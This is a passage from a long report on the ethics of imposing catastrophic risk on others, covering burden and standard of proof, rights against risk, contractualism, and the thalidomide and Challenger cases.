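# The burden of proof on those who take catastrophic risks, and how responsibility grows with the risk

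## The argument and its terms

Many worthwhile activities put other people in danger. Makers of medicines, rocket engineers, physicists, virologists and AI developers have all done work that could injure or kill people who had no part in it, sometimes very many of them. Philosophers, lawyers and regulators disagree about what a person owes to those they endanger. One common answer is that the obligation grows with the danger. The worse the possible outcome, the better the person's reasons must be, the harder they must look for a safer way, and the more they answer for if they go ahead. A risk imposition is any act that exposes other people to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm follows.

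Suppose a farmer wants to clear the stubble from a field before the autumn rain. The quickest way is to burn it, but the summer has been dry, the wind is blowing towards a village of 200 people, and a fire that spread beyond the field could kill everyone there. Ploughing the stubble in would take her four days. She lights the field without asking the villagers or working out how much she would lose by ploughing instead. At noon the wind drops, and the fire goes out at the hedge.

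The argument that she did something wrong has five steps.

1. Exposing other people to danger needs a justification.
2. The justification must be stronger as the danger becomes more probable, larger and less reversible, and as the people who bear it have consented to it less.
3. The person who creates the danger must supply the justification. The people in danger do not have to prove that they are in danger.
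4. The justification must include a real search for lower-risk alternatives, that is, other ways to reach all or most of the goal that expose others to less danger.
5. Whoever goes ahead without such a justification is responsible for the risk they took, even if nothing happens.

Each step has its own history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), it fits important moral intuitions to assume that everyone has a prima facie right (one that holds unless something outweighs it) not to have others put their health or property at risk, though moral theories differ on when that right is outweighed. The second step combines several distinctions that people usually draw separately. Governments at the 1992 Rio conference on environment and development singled out threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Ethicists distinguish risks that people choose from risks that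 others impose on them, and divide imposed risks by whether the person accepts them.

The third and fourth steps both appear in the statement of the 1998 Wingspread conference, where about 35 scientists, lawyers, policy makers and environmentalists met to define a precautionary principle. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, they placed the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity, not on the public, and wanted decision-makers to examine "the full range of alternatives, including no action". The strong precautionary principle requires whoever creates a possible serious danger to show that it is acceptable before going ahead. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) identifies this burden as a mark of the principle's strongest forms. He rejects those forms because, in his view, they forbid every option, including doing nothing,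 which also creates risks.

The classic illustration of the fifth step comes from W. K. Clifford, a Victorian mathematician and philosopher. He imagined a shipowner who stifles his doubts about an unsound vessel, sincerely comes to believe it is safe, and sends it to sea, where it sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths. He then changed the story so that the ship comes home safely, on that voyage and many later ones, and held the owner just as guilty.

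### Burden, standard, search and blame

When people say that the burden of proof is on the developers of a dangerous project, they may mean that the developers have to produce the evidence, that the evidence has to be very strong, that the developers should have looked for another way, or that the developers will be to blame if the project goes wrong. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others.

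The side with the burden of proof must supply the evidence, and it loses the argument if the evidence is not enough. The burden normally falls on the plaintiff in a civil suit and on the prosecutor in a criminal trial, so if neither side proves anything, the defendant wins. Lawyers divide it into a burden of production (bringing enough evidence for the court to consider the issue) and a burden of persuasion (convincing the judge or jury). Outside court, the usual convention is that whoever makes a claim must back it, especially if the claim challenges the status quo. Debaters often dispute who bears the burden, and this kind of dispute is nicknamed "burden tennis".

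Scientists similarly expect whoever claims that an effect exists to show it, and until then the effect stays out of textbooks. For a suspected poison, this custom puts the burden on those who fear it. Regulators once disregarded dangers for lack of scientific proof, and proof linking asbestos to lung disease often came too late to prevent severe damage. Step 3 of the argument instead puts the burden on the maker or user of the substance. The burden can also be shared, as in a proposal by Arcuri described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Opponents of an activity must first bring some evidence that it might cause serious or irreversible harm, and proponents must provide certain information about it to get approval.

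Once it is settled who carries the burden, someone still has to choose the standard of proof, which is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. A proponent who has to show that an activity is safe does not necessarily have to show it with absolute certainty, although critics of precaution have sometimes read the demand that way.

American judges have explained their own thresholds in terms that carry over well. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979) a mother had asked a Texas court to commit her son to a state mental hospital indefinitely, and the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide how strong the state's evidence must be. Chief Justice Burger wrote that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the two sides and indicates how much importance people attach to the decision. He set out three levels:

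- In an ordinary dispute over money, the plaintiff needs only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that the claim is more likely true than not. The two sides share the risk of a mistake about equally.
- In cases with more at stake than money, such as deportation or an accusation of fraud, courts often require "clear and convincing" evidence.
- In a criminal trial the prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, so that society takes almost the whole risk of error on itself.

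Criminal cases require the highest standard of proof because of what the accused stands to lose. In *In re Winship* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court agreed that it would be fundamentally unfair to imprison someone for years on evidence that would suffice only in a civil case.

In Addington, the justices chose the middle standard of proof. They thought a preponderance too weak, because a person should not share the risk of error equally with the state when he stands to lose far more than the state does. But they refused to require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that the state might never have met that standard, even for patients who badly needed treatment.

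The philosopher Richard Rudner had made a similar point about science in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). He argued that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. He compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles is not defective. People rightly want much more confidence in the claim about the drug. Some philosophers deny that the harm from a mistake affects how much evidence scientists need to *believe* a claim, but they accept that it affects how much is needed to act, and the five steps concern only action. For example, an airline that suspects a serious engine defect should delay the flight, even if the evidence falls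 well short of scientific proof.

A duty to search is the obligation to look for lower-risk alternatives before acting, and to show that one has looked. It is separate from the burden and the standard because evidence about a danger doesn't show whether there are safer alternatives. The farmer might prove that her fire is very unlikely to spread without ever having considered the plough. Or she might search hard, find nothing better, and still be unable to justify the danger. Engineers distinguish between removing a hazard, as a factory does when it replaces a flammable material with one that won't burn, and keeping the hazard but adding protection, such as fire-extinguishing equipment. They generally prefer removal, since a hazard that remains can be set off by something nobody foresaw.

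Blame comes last in time, and it too can be separate from the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a bridge that must carry a single, very heavy transport. Without reinforcement, it has a 50% chance of falling down. The people in charge decide not to reinforce it, and it holds. If only the actual outcome matters, they decided rightly, which most people find hard to accept. People can also die even though the risk-taker supplied good evidence and searched properly before going ahead. How much blame a risk-taker deserves also depends on their state of mind. Criminal lawyers use the term recklessness for consciously taking a substantial risk that the circumstances do not justify.

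### Expected harm and catastrophe

The second step needs some measure of how large a danger is. The usual one is expected harm, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Say that the farmer's fire has a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching the village and killing all 200 people:

expected harm = 1/1,000 × 200 deaths = 0.2 deaths

The figure of a fifth of a death is an average, so a thousand such fires would kill about 200 people. Mathematicians have calculated averages of this kind since the 17th century, but risk analysts began calling them "risk" only with the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report on nuclear power.

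A job with a 1 in 5 chance of killing one farmhand also has an expected harm of 0.2 deaths. People disagree about whether this makes the two dangers equally bad. Some people would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of fifty deaths, although the first has twice the expected harm. They want to avoid large disasters more strongly than expected harm alone would justify.

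Whether that preference makes sense depends on what a catastrophe is, and definitions vary. In *Catastrophic Risk*, Stefánsson starts from the train disaster at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people. The country held two days of national mourning, and the regional governor spoke of a catastrophe. Road traffic killed 552 people in Austria in a single year, but few would call that a catastrophe. Stefánsson compares three definitions that treat this contrast differently.

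Peterson defines a catastrophe by a threshold. Let *u(o)* stand for how desirable some person or society considers an outcome *o*. Then *o* is a catastrophe for them if *u(o)* ≤ *n*, where *n* is a level they regard as catastrophically low. Whether something is a catastrophe therefore depends partly on what counts as one outcome. If 155 more people die on the roads because a government raised the speed limit, their deaths may form a single outcome below the threshold. Deaths that share no common decision look more like many separate outcomes, none of them catastrophic.

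Keeney's definition ranks risks instead of outcomes. Of two risks with the same expected number of deaths, the one with more deaths at a lower probability is more catastrophic. In symbols, a probability *p* of *k* deaths is more catastrophic than a probability *p′* of *k′* deaths if *pk* = *p′k′* and *k* > *k′*. So the farmer's fire is more catastrophic than the job that endangers one farmhand. The third definition, Posner's, requires a harm "so great and sudden as to seem discontinuous" with earlier events. Kaprun fits that description, unlike a year of road accidents.

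Catastrophes also differ in scale. Kaprun was a catastrophe for a country or a region, while the influenza pandemic of 1918, which probably killed 50 to 100 million people, was a global one. In the five steps, a catastrophic risk means a chance of mass death, or of irreversible damage to a whole society or to humanity. This is closest to a threshold definition, and unlike Keeney's, it does not require knowing the exact probability.

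### Known probability and deep uncertainty

The 1 in 1,000 figure for the farmer's fire is made up, but sometimes people have figures they can rely on. A player of Russian roulette with one loaded chamber in six has a 1 in 6 chance of dying. Engineers know from long records how often a familiar component fails, and astronomers can calculate with good confidence the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth. These count as known probabilities, though this is a simplification, because strictly only the probabilities for textbook dice and coins are known.

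Under deep uncertainty, nobody can justify a precise probability, and perhaps nobody can even list everything that might happen. Deep uncertainty comes in degrees. Wagner and Weitzman claim at least a 10% chance that global warming will have catastrophic social and economic consequences, which is a lower bound but not an exact figure. Stefánsson thinks that arguably nobody can justify even a lower bound for the probability of human extinction caused by artificial intelligence. Experts will name a probability if asked, but he expects them to admit that it is a guess. The uncertainty is deeper still for people who suspect that some possible disaster has not occurred to them.

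A precise-looking risk estimate can rest on a false assumption. Suppose a factory has three safety valves, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. Multiplying these gives a one in a billion chance that all three fail together, but only if the failures are independent. A single fire may destroy all three valves if they are in the same hall, and one maintenance mistake may disable them all.

Deep uncertainty also prevents a precise calculation of expected harm. If the farmer knew only that the chance of disaster lay between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, the expected harm could be anywhere from 0.02 to 2 deaths. Decision theorists have proposed other rules for such cases. The best known is maximin, which favors the option whose worst outcome is least bad. This rule can sacrifice a large possible gain to avoid a small possible loss. Suppose one option yields 7 or 6 units of value depending on how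 things turn out, and another yields 15 or 5. Maximin favors the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore limits the rule to cases where nobody has reliable probabilities, the decision-makers care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and those outcomes are realistic.

### Where the steps meet real cases

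Making toast and driving a car both put other people at slight risk, so they test the first step, that every danger needs a justification. The third step concerns who must supply the evidence, which was at issue with thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986. British safety law bears on both the second and fourth steps because it contains a working rule for how much effort and money people must spend to reduce a danger.

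This report uses the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity, to test the second and third steps where the possible loss is total. Rudner wanted to know how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would spread, and whether they had asked themselves the question in that form at all. Particle colliders raise the same worry about total loss, and the question of how strong a proof of safety has to be. The report uses research on engineered flu viruses to test the duty to search, and a skier's criminal trial to test the fifth step, on responsibility for the risk taken. All five steps apply to AI companies, and if Stefánsson is right, nobody has more than a guess at the probability of the danger in their case.

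## Making toast and driving: which risks need a justification

A man makes toast, and his toaster might start a fire that kills the woman next door. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) puts the chance at around one in billions. The man has not asked his neighbor, and his only reason is that he prefers toast to bread. Hardly anyone thinks he does wrong. But if exposing other people to danger always needs a justification, he needs one too, and it isn't obvious that his preference is good enough.

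Driving to work, lighting a gas stove and going out with a heavy cold all put other people at some risk. If everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others, and nobody may ever infringe a right, then almost everything people do is wrong. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

Denying that people have a right not to be put at risk is also difficult. Suppose that A loads one chamber of a revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at B, who is asleep, and pulls the trigger. The gun does not fire, and B never learns of it. A has hurt nobody, yet a bystander could rightly have used force to stop him, a court could rightly punish him, and no amount of pleasure would excuse him. Smith takes these as signs that A infringed a right of B's. A good principle would therefore condemn what A did while still allowing people to make toast, and it would also have to give sensible results when a single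 act endangers millions.

### A threshold of probability

The obvious fix is to say that people have a right only against risks above some probability, such as 1 in 500,000. The risk from making toast is far below that threshold, and the risk from ordinary Russian roulette, 1 in 6, is far above it.

Suppose A instead chooses at random from 100,000 six-chambered revolvers, only one of which holds a bullet. B's chance of dying is 1 in 600,000, which is under the threshold, so A would infringe no right. Smith rejects this result, because a bystander could still rightly stop A, and A's enjoyment still doesn't excuse the act. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, since A can always add enough revolvers to bring the risk below it.

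Large groups make more serious trouble. In another of Smith's examples, a man wants to get rid of a toxic chemical. If he dumps it in the pond he shares with a neighbor, the neighbor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. If he dumps it in the river, each of the million people downstream has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. With a threshold between these two figures, the pond infringes one person's right and the river infringes nobody's, so the river looks like the better choice. But if the individual risks are independent, the chance that the river harms at least one person is

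1 − (999,999/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

This is more than 600 times the chance that the pond harms the neighbor.

A threshold below 1 in 1,000,000 would protect the people downstream, but it would also rule out a lot of driving. McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, imagines someone who drives in the country on Sunday mornings for pleasure, and so imposes a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death on Jones, who lives near the road. Jones faces the same probability as each person downstream, so no threshold on individual probability can permit the drive while forbidding the risk to the people downstream. Holm (2016), in *A Right against Risk-Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis*, concludes that the paralysis problem seems fatal to a right against risk without an adequate account of the morally relevant threshold.

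### Rights that good reasons can outweigh

McCarthy holds that people have a right against every risk, however small, but that this right is not absolute. Suppose a woman falls ill while her neighbor is on vacation, and his house contains plenty of the drug that would save her. She may take a dose of his drug, but she then owes him for it. Following the philosopher Judith Thomson, McCarthy treats the debt as evidence that she infringed the neighbor's right, though permissibly. She would have been wrong to take the drug for a little pleasure, or if the neighbor had needed it to stay alive. Roughly, people may infringe a right if the good that results sufficiently outweighs the burden on the right's holder.

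McCarthy measures the burden of justifying a risk by its expected harm, so the pleasure of a Sunday drive is enough to justify the small danger to Jones. Speeding usually isn't worth the danger, but it may be if the driver is taking a critically injured passenger to a hospital. In normal circumstances, nothing justifies exposing someone to high levels of radiation. This sliding scale closely resembles the second of the five steps. It also rules out the man's act in the river case, where he would infringe a million people's rights instead of one person's.

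Critics object that rights of this kind seem to count for very little if a wish for toast can outweigh the neighbor's right. Many philosophers think that a right should not give way to someone else's small pleasures. McCarthy can answer that the wish for toast outweighs only a one-in-billions chance of death, and that the right becomes much harder to outweigh as the chance grows.

Roulette is a harder case. Suppose the driver got the same pleasure from firing a revolver with a million chambers at Jones as from a Sunday drive, and the risk to Jones was also the same. Many people would still allow only the drive. McCarthy suggests that intentions make the difference, since the shooter means to endanger Jones and the driver merely foresees the danger. Smith replies with the example of a man whose toaster is broken and who is offered a slice of toast if he plays low-risk roulette on his neighbor.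 The man wants only the toast, but his act is hardly better than it would be if he wanted to endanger his neighbor.

Compensation is meant to soften the infringement. If every infringement creates a duty to compensate, people can carry on with useful activities and pay for the damage. Holm finds serious practical problems with this strategy too. An obvious one is that the risk-taker has to find the victims. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, imagines three chemicals, each of which reaches 1,000 people:

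| Chemical | Disease | Cases without the chemical | Cases with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | a rare liver cancer | almost 0 | 5 |
| B | leukemia | 10 | 15 |
| C | lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

Each chemical causes five extra cases, but doctors can identify the victims only of chemical A. They can tell that chemical B caused about five of the fifteen leukemias, but not which five. The effect of chemical C can't be distinguished from ordinary chance variation, so no one could tell from the case numbers that it had harmed anyone. A manufacturer that promised to compensate its victims could reliably keep the promise only for chemical A.

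### Improbable harm and abnormal harm

Smith's own answer distinguishes how improbable a harm is from how abnormal it is. He calls a harm abnormal if it would need a special explanation beyond the act itself. If the toaster killed the neighbor, people would ask what had gone wrong, such as whether the wiring was faulty or the man had fallen asleep. If A killed B at roulette, nobody would need to ask, because the bullet had to be in some chamber, however many revolvers A had chosen from.

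Smith makes this more precise by ranking possible situations, with the most normal at rank 0. If B dies in some of the most normal situations in which A acts, B's death has an abnormality of 0, and the risk in this sense is as high as it can be. If B dies only in situations at least seven ranks less normal, his death has an abnormality of 7. People have a right that others not expose them to harms whose abnormality is below some threshold. Roulette infringes that right, but making toast doesn't. The farmer who burned her stubble in a dry wind would also count as exposing others to a harm of low abnormality, because a fire that spreads in such weather needs little special explanation, whether the chance of it spreading was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

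The river case is less straightforward because it depends on how people are exposed to the poison. If the amount people swallow varies from day to day, and the high end of the ordinary range is harmful, then harm to any of them would be normal, and dumping the chemical would infringe a million people's rights. But suppose high fences and trespass laws keep people away from the water. Any injury would then need a special explanation, such as how the victim got past the fence, so the dumping might infringe nobody's rights. Smith admits that the chance of harming at least one person could still be just as high, for instance because more people live downstream. He suggests that anyone who still objects should look for a reason other than individual rights.

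That concedes a lot when the danger is great. The managers of a chemical plant may know from long records how often fences, valves and alarms fail. Each accident needs its own explanation, but the managers can predict roughly how many accidents to expect.

In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) relies on control instead of normality. A car can easily kill a pedestrian, but a driver who pays attention and follows the rules can be sufficiently sure that she won't kill one, as long as pedestrians follow the rules too. A general ban on driving would restrict drivers more than the danger warrants. Steigleder therefore counts careful driving among the risks that people may generally take. He also includes risks of moderate, temporary harm, such as giving a colleague a cold, and risks of damage that the person responsible can and will almost fully make up for.

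Every other risk needs a special reason. Steigleder places the burden on the person who creates the danger because that person has the power to decide whether to act, while the people around them can only bear the result. This argument directly supports the third of the five steps.

Steigleder's account of driving, which he admits is controversial, covers accidents better than it covers exhaust fumes. The fumes from many cars together endanger people's health, although one car's fumes have no relevant effect. No single driver can remove that danger by staying at home, so Steigleder leaves it to governments to regulate.

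### Adding up harms and exchanging risks

If we simply add up expected harm, the river is a thousand times worse than the pond, because the river has 1 expected victim and the pond has 0.001. On this view, an act is permissible if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms, so making toast and driving carefully are both clearly permissible.

The encyclopedia article *Risk Ethics* gives a standard objection to adding up gains and losses, that the sum ignores who gains and who loses. By that sum, a large enough gain to one person can always justify a loss to another, and endangering somebody else is no worse than endangering oneself for the same gain. Smith adds that roulette, with enough revolvers, could come out better than making toast. Defenders of adding up might accept an odd result about an imaginary case. The objection about who gains and who loses is harder to dismiss, since it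 applies to any factory whose owners take the profits while the neighbors breathe the fumes.

Sven Ove Hansson has proposed a fair exchange of risks that would meet this objection. On his view, others may override a person's prima facie right against risk only within a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers, for example, accept the danger from each other's cars because each of them gets to drive. Steigleder objects that pedestrians and cyclists who never drive get nothing from this exchange. Widening it to cover all the dangers people create for one another would include non-drivers, but then it is hard to check whether the exchange is fair.

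Steigleder's own condition for long-term practices is looser. Some people may bear more risk than others, as long as the practice protects everyone's rights better than its absence would. Society must act as an insurer for the people who are harmed, and those who benefit most from the practice should contribute most to the insurance.

### Justifying a danger to each person

Contractualists also care about who bears the danger. In the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on their own behalf, and nobody may add together the complaints of many. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* (Endörfer 2025) gives the example of killing a man named Bob to spare ten million people slight discomfort. Contractualists forbid the killing because they compare Bob's death with the discomfort of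 one other person.

They disagree about what to compare when nobody knows who will suffer. Endörfer imagines ten million people who live under flight paths but never fly. Each has a 1 in 1,000,000 lifetime chance of being severely injured by falling aircraft parts, so on average ten of them will be. One of the ten is Jeb, an Amish farmer who loses his left arm while working in his field.

Ex ante contractualists judge an act by each person's chances beforehand. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance of losing an arm gives someone only a weak complaint against flying, and a passenger who could never fly again would have a stronger one, so they conclude that flying is permissible. Ex post contractualists judge an act by the harm they expect someone to suffer. They can't name the victims in advance, but they are almost certain there will be some, and they count each victim's complaint in full. Losing an arm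 is worse than never flying again, so they conclude that flying is wrong. Critics find this absurdly strict because it would rule out many ordinary activities.

Endörfer defends the ex post view by bringing in compensation. Suppose that $500,000 would fully make up for Jeb's injury. Society could promise that sum to every victim, or it could give everyone under the flight paths 50 cents in advance and pay the victims nothing more. Beforehand, both schemes have the same expected value to each person:

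$500,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.50

Ex ante contractualists therefore have no reason to prefer the scheme that pays the victims, and if the advance payment rose to a dollar, they would have to prefer the advance payment. Endörfer thinks it callous to give Jeb so little and tell him that nobody owes him anything more. He argues that ex post contractualists can permit flying if the victims receive full compensation.

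Endörfer's opponents can reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man, whatever the compensation scheme. He answers that if this duty requires help worth about $500,000 to Jeb, ex post contractualists can permit flying on the same terms, and the ex ante view loses its main advantage. If it requires only a ride to the hospital, he argues, the ex ante view is still callous.

The difference between the two views becomes starker as the numbers grow. Suppose a new industrial process gives each of the world's eight billion people a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of dying:

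expected deaths = 8,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 8,000

The danger to each person is no greater than the danger to Jones from the Sunday drive. Ex ante contractualists count only the strongest individual complaint, so the objection to the process is equally weak whether it endangers one person or eight billion. That conflicts with the second of the five steps, under which a larger danger needs a stronger justification.

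If the deaths are independent, ex post contractualists expect thousands of people to have the gravest possible complaint, which no payment can make up for. They would forbid the process unless it spared more people a comparable harm. Endörfer makes this exception for ambulances. If letting them speed kills one person and making them obey the traffic rules kills two, letting them speed is justifiable to everyone.

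### Asking the people in danger

Asking people whether they accept the danger might seem simpler. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a single patient or research participant can veto some medical interventions, even if many expert physicians disagree. If people understand a risk and freely accept it, the person who creates it usually needs no further justification.

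Even when people accept a risk, it matters why they accept it. Steigleder contrasts a dying patient who agrees to a dangerous operation with a worker who agrees to handle dangerous chemicals because he would otherwise have no job. The surgeon may operate, since she did not cause the patient's plight. The employer may not rely on the worker's agreement if she could easily install protective equipment or make the product another way. In effect, Steigleder requires the employer to look for a lower-risk alternative before she accepts anyone's consent.

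Most large projects endanger too many people for individual consent to work. If everyone in a region had a veto, one refusal would stop a bridge or a power station. Among a million people, someone will nearly always refuse. Often the developers can't say exactly who belongs to the affected group.

Developers could hold a vote or a public hearing instead. A vote may be a fair way to decide, but it is not informed consent, because those who voted against the project would still have to live with a danger they never agreed to. Also, a patient accepts or refuses a treatment that the doctor has already chosen, while the neighbors of a planned chemical plant may want a different process or site. They can ask for one only if they take part while the developers are still comparing alternatives.

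Some philosophers still defend a collective form of consent, in which a person's power over a decision depends on what she stands to lose. Someone who would lose her life might keep a veto, but the owner of a worthless strip of land that other people need to survive would not. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, defend a similar rule for elections and referendums, under which the weight of a person's vote depends only on how far the decision affects her interests.

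These proposals suit a dam that might flood one valley, because the valley's residents would get the most say. They are less useful for a scheme to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which would affect everyone alive. If the scheme could kill any of them, and a threat to one's life brings a veto, eight billion people have a veto again. Its planners could multiply each person's stake by the probability of losing it, but then a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of death would give a person hardly any say.

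### When everyone is in danger together

An industrial process with 8,000 expected deaths might kill about 8,000 people separately, or it might have a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of killing all eight billion people at once and otherwise kill nobody. Each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. But if everyone dies at once, nobody is left to pay or receive compensation.

Under a threshold of 1 in 500,000, nobody has a complaint in either case. On McCarthy's scale, the risk of extinction does count as eight billion infringements, but each is as slight as the one against Jones, and nobody would be left to compensate afterwards. On Smith's view, the answer depends on whether human extinction would need a special explanation. People may not agree on that for a new, poorly understood process, because nobody yet knows what its normal results are.

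Adding up expected deaths gives 8,000 in both cases. By that measure, a process that saved 10,000 lives for certain would be permissible even if it might end humanity. People who are especially averse to large disasters will reject that conclusion. Hansson's fair exchange is harder to satisfy. Everyone bears an equal share of the danger, but the system must also benefit each of them, and most people create no comparable danger for the developers in return.

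Ex ante contractualists have no more reason to object to a shared catastrophe than to the scattered deaths. On the ex post side, Endörfer counts a harm at full weight only if it is foreseeable, meaning that the probability of at least one person suffering it is near one. Scattered deaths easily pass this test, but a shared catastrophe fails it because the chance that nobody dies is 999,999 in a million. When a harm is not foreseeable in this sense, Endörfer allows that ex post contractualists may discount a complaint by its improbability. They could then forbid a process that would almost certainly kill 8,000 people and permit one that might kill everyone.

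Steigleder avoids this result because he treats the number of possible victims as a reason in itself. He never counts a danger that could strike a great many people among the generally permissible risks, even if it seems controllable. Developers would have to get the consent of everyone affected or show that the project protects people from something worse. He also wants society to insure the victims of continuing practices, but no society would be left to do so after a global catastrophe. He advises special precaution with catastrophic risks and would rather tolerate measures that are too strong than too weak, unless the measures could themselves cause a catastrophe.

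## Thalidomide and Challenger: who had to prove what

When the evidence about a danger is inconclusive, the side with the burden of proof loses. In 1960 a drug company had to convince an American regulator that thalidomide, a sleeping pill, was safe. It couldn't, and the pill turned out to cause severe birth defects. In 1986 rocket engineers came to believe that they had to convince NASA that launching the space shuttle Challenger was unsafe. They failed, and the launch killed seven astronauts.

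### An easy application

In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company asked the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell thalidomide under the name Kevadon. Thalidomide was a German sedative that doctors often prescribed for morning sickness. According to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*, it was already on sale in about two dozen countries. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that West Germans were taking a million doses a day.

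The application went to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist and physician who had joined the FDA a month earlier. It was the second she had reviewed. In her autobiography, which WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026) quotes, she recalled that her supervisors gave it to her because they expected no problems with sleeping pills.

Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 after a public outcry over an earlier drug disaster. The act required a manufacturer to present evidence that a new drug was safe before selling it. But the FDA had only 60 days to object, and if it did nothing, the company could start selling. In practice, Merrell's burden of proof depended on how closely the FDA was paying attention, because if the reviewers ran out of time or missed a weakness, the drug would go on sale although nobody had shown that it was safe.

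Kelsey noticed that Merrell relied on anecdotal testimony where it should have had clinical data. She ruled the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period, and asked for more evidence. She did this several times, according to the FDA historian John Swann in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

Merrell was not used to such treatment. Joseph Murray, the executive who dealt with the FDA, had been on friendly terms with its staff. The historian Cheryl Warsh says in Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* that they met for long lunches and martinis, and that applications generally got passed. Murray now repeatedly called, wrote to and visited Kelsey. The company had five tons of thalidomide waiting in American warehouses (Warsh 2018). Warsh also points out that Kelsey worked in a team with chemists and other pharmacologists,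 although the popular story has her facing the corporation alone.

Kelsey did not know about the birth defects when she first sent the application back. According to the FDA, she refused to approve it because Merrell's evidence was inadequate. If she had needed to prove that thalidomide was dangerous, she would have had to approve it in 1960. Merrell withdrew the application only after evidence from other countries made it clear that the drug caused severe birth defects.

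Estimates usually put the number of affected children at more than 10,000 worldwide and 17 in the United States. American children were affected because the 1938 act allowed companies to distribute unapproved drugs for testing. Swann told Smithsonian Magazine, for *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*, that the act did not detail how anyone should oversee those tests. American doctors were therefore giving thalidomide to patients while Merrell was failing to show that it was safe enough to sell. After the danger became known, Kelsey and her team had to track down the doses.

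The scandal pushed Congress into amending the act in 1962, after years of debate. Companies now had to submit a plan for safe clinical trials before they began testing, according to the University of Chicago Magazine. They also had to show that a new drug was effective as well as safe. If the FDA did not object in time, the drug now stayed off the market instead of going on sale, so the burden of proof no longer depended on a reviewer's vigilance.

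The conclusive evidence of thalidomide's danger came from countries that had allowed the drug. In effect, Americans waited while patients elsewhere took the risk. If every regulator had waited as Kelsey did, the danger might have stayed hidden until somebody sold the drug, unless Merrell and its German partner had discovered it through their own research.

### The night before the launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* was due to take off from Florida on the morning of January 28, 1986. The company Morton Thiokol had built its two solid-fuel booster rockets in segments in Utah, and workers had joined the segments at the launch site. Two rubber O-rings, each a little over a quarter of an inch thick, sealed each of these joints.

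When a booster ignites, the pressure inside it pulls each joint slightly open. The gap reaches its full width after about 0.6 seconds. The O-rings have to move into position and seal it before then, or hot gas escapes. Rubber that has been squeezed springs back more slowly when it is cold. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who worked on the seals, compared using cold O-rings to filling a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

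Engineers had found signs of leaks on earlier flights. The worst leak came in January 1985, when the O-rings were at 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature of any launch so far. Gas blew past the primary O-ring in two joints and blackened the grease between the rings. For the new launch, forecasters expected an air temperature of 26°F (−3°C).

Much of what is known about that evening comes from testimony in the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*. At about 8:45 p.m., Thiokol's engineers and managers in Utah joined a teleconference with NASA officials in Florida and at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which was responsible for the boosters. After the engineers presented their evidence, Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, recommended not launching until the O-rings were at 53°F or above.

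The NASA officials were unconvinced. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked past an O-ring in October 1985, at 75°F. The officials asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he said he didn't have the data to do so. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights under the existing rules. He warned that NASA might not launch until April if it had to wait for 53°F.

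Mulloy also had technical arguments. He thought that the second O-ring would seal the joint even if gas got past the first. An O-ring had sealed quickly enough in two tests at 30°F, although the engineers had used a test device rather than an actual joint. The coldest test he knew of that included both the O-ring and the putty shielding it from hot gas was at 40°F.

Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. The managers took some reassurance from tests in which an O-ring still sealed after engineers had cut pieces out of it. Jerry Mason, the most senior manager, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. As Boisjoly remembered it, no engineer in the room spoke in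 favor of launching.

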